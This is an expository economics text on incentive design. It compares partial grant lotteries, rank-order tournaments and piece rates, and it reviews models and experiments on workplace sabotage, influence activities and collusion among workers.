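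They compare an ordinary competition with a partial lottery, in which the funder draws lots among the proposals that are good enough, as the British Academy does. If 45% of applicants qualify for the draw but there is money for only 15%, each qualifier has a one-in-three chance of a grant. A place in the draw is then worth a third as much as a certain grant, so researchers will give up only a third as much for it.

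The table uses their main example and assumes that reviewers judge proposals perfectly. The best possible project is worth 1. In the last column, winning also brings the researcher prestige or promotion worth 0.25, which doesn't benefit science.

| How the funder chooses 15% of applicants | Value per grant | Waste per grant | Net gain to science | Net gain if winning also brings prestige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
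| Best 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Draw among the best 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The competition funds better projects, but the effort of identifying them uses up most of their value. Compared with the competition, the lottery loses 0.14 of value per grant but avoids 0.25 of waste, even though three times as many people write serious proposals. If winning also brings prestige, researchers compete harder but the same projects win, so science would be slightly better off without the competition.

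Gross and Bergstrom chose these parameters to illustrate the model, not to match data, so the results do not show how many applicants a real funder should let into a draw. But some results are general. The net gain per grant from a partial lottery depends on the share of applicants who qualify for the draw, not on how many of them win. In an ordinary competition with perfect reviewers, as the share of successful applicants falls toward zero, so does the net gain per grant. With inaccurate reviewers, the gain stays above zero, because researchers have less reason to perfect a proposal when reviewers can't tell the best ones apart. A funder that exaggerates how precise its judgements are may therefore increase waste.

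A funder could also create several tiers, with better odds in the higher ones. In the model, the value and waste of a tiered draw fall between those of a competition and a simple draw. By 2019, funders including New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation were using partial lotteries. Gross and Bergstrom knew of no data then that compared the efficiency of partial lotteries with that of ordinary competitions.

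Australia's experience suggests that simpler forms don't solve the problem. In 2014 its National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of applications for its main project grants, and researchers then spent more time on them. This is what we would expect if the value of a grant determines how hard people compete for it, but one case cannot prove the theory, since other things may have changed that year.

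Gross and Bergstrom also suggest awarding money for completed research. Researchers would still compete, but by doing research instead of describing it. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that this could favour people who are already successful, create new barriers for groups that have had fewer opportunities, and encourage researchers to pursue whatever the funder measures.

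## Sabotage and office politics under the two schemes

Sabotage is effort that lowers a rival's output or measured performance. In the sales tournament, making a colleague lose a sale, for instance by withholding a message from the colleague's best customer, would improve a worker's chance of coming first as much as making an extra sale himself. On a piece rate, it would earn him nothing. Sabotage therefore makes the two schemes differ even when workers are risk neutral and firms can set all payments freely.

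*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) gives the example of Microsoft, which ranked employees against each other under its chief executive Steve Ballmer. The top performers got bonuses and promotions, and those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. One engineer reported that people would "openly sabotage other people's efforts". More subtly, people withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead. The same people presumably also wrote useful software. Productive effort and rent-seeking can occur in the same job, and a prize for coming first rewards both.

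### Adding sabotage to the tournament

*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) shows that some compression of pay is efficient when workers' rewards depend on comparisons with each other, because it reduces uncooperative behaviour. Personnel managers often say that fairly equal pay promotes harmony among workers, but Lazear found this far from obvious, since better workers may resent equal pay.

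His model adds one term to the tournament without sabotage. Let d be the damage a worker does to his rival's output. (Papers on the subject often write θ for this, which stands for the social value share here.) As Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, restate the model, the first worker's output is

q₁ = μ₁ − d₂ + ε₁

His cost, C(μ₁, d₁), rises with both his effort and the damage he does. He wins if his output is higher than his rival's, which means that

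(μ₁ + d₁) − (μ₂ + d₂) > ε₂ − ε₁

Effort and damage have the same effect on who wins. If both workers choose the same amounts of each, a little more of either raises the chance of winning by g(0) times that amount. Each worker therefore stops where

marginal cost of effort = (W1 − W2) × g(0)

marginal cost of sabotage = (W1 − W2) × g(0)

A piece rate pays a worker r for each unit he produces and nothing for reducing his rival's output, so he does no sabotage. In the tournament, both workers sabotage each other equally, so neither gains an advantage.

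Without sabotage, the best prize spread is V/g(0). If a firm offers that spread when sabotage is possible, the last unit of effort costs a worker V and produces V, so giving it up barely changes the total gain. The last unit of sabotage also costs the worker V, but it destroys output worth V, so avoiding it saves 2V. A slightly narrower spread therefore increases the total gain by reducing both effort and sabotage.

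Suppose V = 1, σ = 0.5 and the combined cost of effort μ and sabotage d is μ²/2 + kd²/2, so that a higher k raises the cost of sabotage relative to effort. The best prize spread is then (k − 1)/(k + 1) times what it would be without sabotage.

| k | Best prize spread | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Net gain for each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage impossible | 1.772 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
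| 9 | 1.418 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.063 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.591 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(When k is 4 or 2, the loser has to pay the firm a small amount.)

When k is 9, workers do only one unit of sabotage for every nine units of effort, but their net gain is 29% below the 0.5 that the piece rate still gives them. Narrowing the spread from its original 1.772 raises each worker's net gain only from 0.33 to 0.36.

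When k is 1 or less, the firm should pay a flat wage. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi call workers "hawks" if they find sabotage easier than work. Two hawks competing for any positive prize spread would destroy more than they produced.

Competition between employers limits the waste from sabotage, but not harm to people outside the firm, because sabotage reduces the output from which a firm pays its workers.

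The same problem arises under other kinds of relative pay, such as a base wage plus the difference between a worker's output and a colleague's. The worker then earns as much by reducing the colleague's output by one unit as by raising his own by one unit.

### Evidence on pay differences and sabotage

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) ran repeated laboratory tournaments and found that wider pay spreads increased both effort and sabotage, as Lazear's two conditions predict. Participants did less damage when the experimenters called it "sabotage". This suggests that guilt partly deters sabotage, and a firm might be able to increase that guilt without changing anyone's pay. Communication between the employer and the workers also helped when they agreed on flat prizes and higher output. Participants in the role of employer chose tournaments more often when sabotage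 was impossible.

Evidence of sabotage in ordinary workplaces is scarce because people who sabotage their colleagues don't record it. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 1998 survey by Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey, which found that Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. Like sabotage, withholding help can put a colleague behind, though it isn't the same as doing damage.

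Tachibanaki and Takeuchi looked for signs that firms respond by compressing pay. They used a survey of 1,861 white-collar employees of large Japanese companies in five industries, and classified people as hawks or doves by their attitudes to work. Among employees aged 30 to 39, pay differences were smaller in industries with more hawks (a correlation of −0.51). Among those aged 40 to 49, pay differences were larger in industries with more hawks (a correlation of 0.71). Tachibanaki and Takeuchi conclude that firms compress young employees' pay to prevent sabotage, but with only five industries, correlations of this size could easily be chance. Their measure of hawkishness is also indirect, because it gives the most weight to whether people expect promotion, and ambitious employees don't necessarily sabotage their colleagues.

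### Influencing the person who awards the prize

An employee can also try to win by influencing the judge. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, start from the fact that managers often depend on information from people with a personal stake in the decision. Those people have reason to spend time shaping what they report. As a result, the organization makes worse decisions and gets less work done. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that influence activities can also have benefits, presumably because some of what employees tell their managers is true and useful.

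Self-promotion, unlike sabotage, can benefit a worker under both schemes. Suppose a manager can't count output and sees only μ + h, where h is the effect of a worker's efforts to impress. If piece-rate pay depends on the manager's assessment, the worker raises h until its marginal cost equals r. In a tournament, he raises it until its marginal cost equals (W1 − W2) × g(0). If impressing the manager costs 9h²/2 and the cost of effort is μ²/2 as before, the best piece rate falls from 1 to 0.9 and the best spread falls by the same proportion. Each worker's net gain is 0.45 under either scheme, so Lazear and Rosen's equality holds with self-promotion, though not with sabotage.

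When firms use tournaments because output is hard to measure, the tournaments may still be more open to influence in practice than piece rates, since a supervisor's impression is easier to sway than a sales count.

Milgrom and Roberts describe three ways to discourage influence activities. An organization can restrict access to decision makers, change its decision criteria to favour people who do well at productive work, or pay people directly for spending their time productively. They show that an efficient organization uses financial incentives only as a last resort.

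For example, a company might announce that it will promote the salesperson with the best record, even though another might make a slightly better manager. It will sometimes choose the wrong person, but its staff will have less reason to spend time trying to win the director's favor. The draws among applicants of similar ability also reduced waste at the expense of a slightly worse choice.

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, explains that employees care so much about these decisions because changing jobs is costly and contracts usually don't compensate them for decisions made after they join. He recommends limiting managers' discretion over decisions that matter a lot to the people affected but little to the organization. For instance, a company might assign offices by seniority, since time spent arguing for the corner office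 is nearly pure rent-seeking if it makes little difference to the company who gets it.

Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage might be useful when it discourages wasteful effort. If one employee keeps lobbying the boss for a promotion, colleagues may undermine him, and he may then lobby less. Similarly, exposing a politician's lies hurts the politician but gives voters better information.

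The gain depends on sabotage discouraging its target. In Lazear's model, sabotage doesn't discourage the target, because a fixed prize spread induces the same effort with or without it. For example, the two department heads competing for a bonus pool of 2 wasted 1.27 making their own cases when σ was 0.5. If they could also disparage each other's cases, with k at 9, they would waste 1.41 in total. Exposing a false claim is easier to defend, since it can lead to a better decision even if it doesn't reduce lobbying.

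### Stuffing envelopes

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) found that tournaments increased effort only when there was no office politics. The figures below come from their 2007 working paper, which describes the experiment.

The 160 participants were students working in groups of eight for 30 minutes. They filled in a form letter, printed it, put it in an envelope and addressed the envelope by hand. Each letter took 60 to 90 seconds. The work was real, since the letters were going to candidates for a job in the economics department.

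Afterwards, the students counted each other's envelopes and rated the quality of one randomly chosen envelope from each person on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. Carpenter and colleagues later hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to count and rate all the envelopes, which gave them an independent standard.

Under the piece rate, students earned $1 per unit of quality-adjusted output, which was the number of envelopes multiplied by the quality rating. The tournament added a $25 bonus for the student with the highest quality-adjusted output. In the basic version of each scheme, pay depended only on the supervisor's assessment, while in the peer-review version it depended on the average assessment by the supervisor and the other seven students. Peer review made no significant difference under the piece rate, so Carpenter and colleagues combined the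 two piece-rate groups.

| Scheme | Envelopes per student | Quality-adjusted, letter carrier's rating | Quality-adjusted, other students' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, supervisor only | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament with peer review | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When only the supervisor's assessment counted, the bonus added about 1.1 envelopes per student, or about 1.2 after adjusting for quality. The statistical evidence for this increase of roughly 10% is fairly weak (p = 0.06 for the number of envelopes). When peers' ratings counted, quality-adjusted output was about 13% lower than under the piece rate.

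Students often misreported each other's work in the tournaments. Nearly 80% of their counts were correct under the piece rate, compared with less than 60% in the basic tournament and less than 50% in the tournament with peer review. In nine cases, all with peer review, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. Students mainly undercounted rivals who had produced more than they had. They also gave unfairly low quality ratings, which are easier to excuse than a wrong count.

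Some of the sabotage had no financial motive. In the basic tournament, students' ratings of each other didn't affect anyone's pay, but they still credited their rivals with almost one quality-adjusted envelope too few. With peer review, the shortfall was about two. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that nearly half of the sabotage with peer review may have been an emotional response to competition. If so, making sabotage unprofitable would not be enough to eliminate it.

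Nobody destroyed any envelopes, so the fall in output came from students producing fewer and worse ones. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to students expecting sabotage. Only 60% of students in the tournament with peer review said they had expected others to report their output correctly, compared with almost 90% of all students. After adjusting for this expectation, output in the tournament with peer review was no longer lower than under the piece rate.

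This explanation is plausible, but the students answered the question at the end of the session, so someone who had done little work might have blamed unfair colleagues. The low ratings also reduced what students earned for each envelope, as well as their chance of the bonus. Their peers credited them with about 21% less than the letter carrier did, so a student who foresaw this had less reason to work even if he never expected to win.

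The tournament bonus came on top of the piece rate, so the experiment doesn't show that a tournament produces more than an equally expensive piece rate. Based on the letter carrier's ratings, eight students would have earned about $89 in total on the piece rate and about $123 in the basic tournament, 39% more money for about 10% more output. Carpenter and colleagues note that the bonus would be worthwhile only if envelopes sold for a high enough price. Their figures imply at least $3.67 each, although the working paper prints $3.57. They explain that they could not equalize expected pay in advance because they did not know the students' abilities.

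The comparison between the two tournaments is more informative about sabotage because both offered the same bonus. Students produced about 2.5 fewer envelopes when their rivals' ratings counted.

Spanish football provides a similar example outside the laboratory. In the mid-1990s the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. As Chowdhury and Gürtler report, Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that teams then used more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the number of goals did not change overall. Counting defenders as saboteurs is debatable, since stopping goals is part of the game, but the fouls fit the theory better.

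### Fruit pickers who held back

Under relative pay, workers who like each other may work less hard so as not to hurt their colleagues. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied fruit pickers whose employer moved them from relative pay to a piece rate. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under the piece rate.

*Relative and Absolute Incentives*, an earlier version of the study, reports that under the original scheme a worker's pay fell as the average productivity of his co-workers rose. The scheme was therefore not a rank-order tournament. Suppose a farm pays each of 11 pickers $80 a day multiplied by the ratio of his output to the average output of the other ten. If one picks 10% more than everybody else, he earns $8 more and the others each lose about 80 cents, so together they lose almost exactly what he gains.

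Bandiera and colleagues found that pickers on relative pay partly took into account the losses their effort caused coworkers, especially when working alongside friends. Under the piece rate, where hard work didn't reduce anyone else's pay, working with friends made no difference to productivity. This makes it less likely that productivity rose after the switch to piece rates only because of some other change on the farm, such as better picking conditions.

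Bandiera and colleagues found that the pickers held back only when they could monitor each other. A picker who cared about his friends' pay for its own sake would also have held back when nobody could see him. The pattern looks more like cooperation, in which each person works slowly as long as the others do too.

Lazear and Rosen assumed that workers would not collude in this way. The pickers' behaviour also shows that relative pay can fail as an incentive without sabotage, although a large promotion might have been harder to give up than a few dollars a day.

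### How workers game a piece rate

Piece rates cause problems of their own, because workers concentrate on whatever the employer counts. Suppose a company wants a salesperson to spend 30 hours a week selling and 10 hours helping existing customers. An hour of selling is worth $50 to the company, and an hour of help is worth $80 because it keeps customers from leaving. But the company can't tell whose help kept which customer, so it pays only for sales. The salesperson moves all 10 hours to selling, and the company loses $300 a week before paying any commission. On a fixed salary, he would have no financial reason to neglect existing customers.

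In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed a general theory of this problem. When tasks compete for a worker's attention, stronger incentives for one draw effort away from the others. If an important task is hard to measure, the employer may do best to weaken the incentives for the measurable tasks or pay a fixed wage. Stewart, in *Adverse Selection and Pay Equality*, lists both neglected tasks and sabotage as reasons earlier studies gave for weakening the link between pay and performance.

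A salesperson paid per sale has reason to neglect existing customers, but a prize for whoever sold the most would encourage the same neglect. This is an argument against strong incentives of any kind, so it doesn't by itself favour tournaments. A tournament avoids the problem only if the judge can take unmeasured work into account, for example by promoting the person who seems most valuable overall. But employees then have more reason to influence the judge, so a firm may have to choose between a scheme that encourages workers to manipulate the measure and one that encourages them to seek the boss's favour.

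Inspecting quality can help, as it did in the envelope experiment. The piece rate was $1 per envelope, but pay also depended on the supervisor's quality rating, so students had less reason to scribble the addresses. As a result, quality was about the same as in the basic tournament. But a firm has to pay someone to check quality, which offsets some of the savings from not supervising the work itself.

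Piece rates also give workers no direct reason to help each other. Suppose a worker could raise a colleague's output by two units by giving up one unit of his own. With a piece rate of 1, helping costs him 1 in pay. In a tournament that gives the same incentive for effort, it costs him about 3 in expected pay, because his output falls by three units relative to his colleague's. Two workers on a piece rate could agree to help each other, and both would earn 1 more. In the tournament, their chances of winning would stay the same, so they would gain nothing.

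A piece rate doesn't always rule out sabotage. If two salespeople on commission share a list of customers, one can gain by hiding a promising lead from the other and making the sale himself. The piece rate removes the incentive to harm a colleague only when the harm doesn't raise the worker's own output.

### Keeping rivals apart

Sabotage requires access to a rival or to his reputation. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Lazear suggested separating contestants physically, since employees in different locations find it harder to affect each other's work. A firm can also consider outside candidates for a promotion, as Kong-Pin Chen proposed in 2005. Good work improves an employee's chances against all the candidates, but he can't easily sabotage those who work elsewhere.

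Larger tournaments can reduce sabotage for a similar reason. If ten equal workers compete for one prize, producing one more unit helps a worker against all nine rivals. Lowering one rival's output by a unit improves the worker's own chance of winning only a ninth as much, and it also helps the other eight rivals. A 2008 experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch found that group size made no difference to sabotage, but each act of sabotage there reduced every opponent's output, so the argument didn't apply.

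With more than two contestants, saboteurs can also choose their targets, and they usually choose the strongest. Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that talented people may therefore avoid the tournament, or hold back early on so they don't become targets. Keeping interim results secret can prevent this. In an experiment they describe, people worked harder in the early rounds when they didn't know who was ahead. An employer could also give a prize to everyone except the person in last place, which would make the weakest contestants the best targets.

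Handicaps, which Lazear and Rosen recommended for contestants of unequal ability, can make sabotage worse. They make close finishes more likely, which is when sabotage is most useful. Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury found more interference between horses in British races where the better horses carried extra weight.

Letting rivals get to know each other has mixed effects. In experiments, people who can retaliate sabotage each other less, though retaliation sometimes escalates. *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010) compared people who faced the same opponent repeatedly with those who changed opponents. People with a constant opponent sabotaged less often, but more heavily when they did. They also performed worse, mainly because the less able among them did poorly.

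Separating rivals may also remove one of the best reasons for holding a tournament, its protection against common shocks. Salespeople in the same office share more of their luck than salespeople in different cities, but they can sabotage each other more easily. If a firm holds its tournament between cities, the workers can do each other less harm, but the winner may be the one whose city had a better year. The firm gets both advantages only when workers too far apart to sabotage each other face the same shock, such as a national recession.
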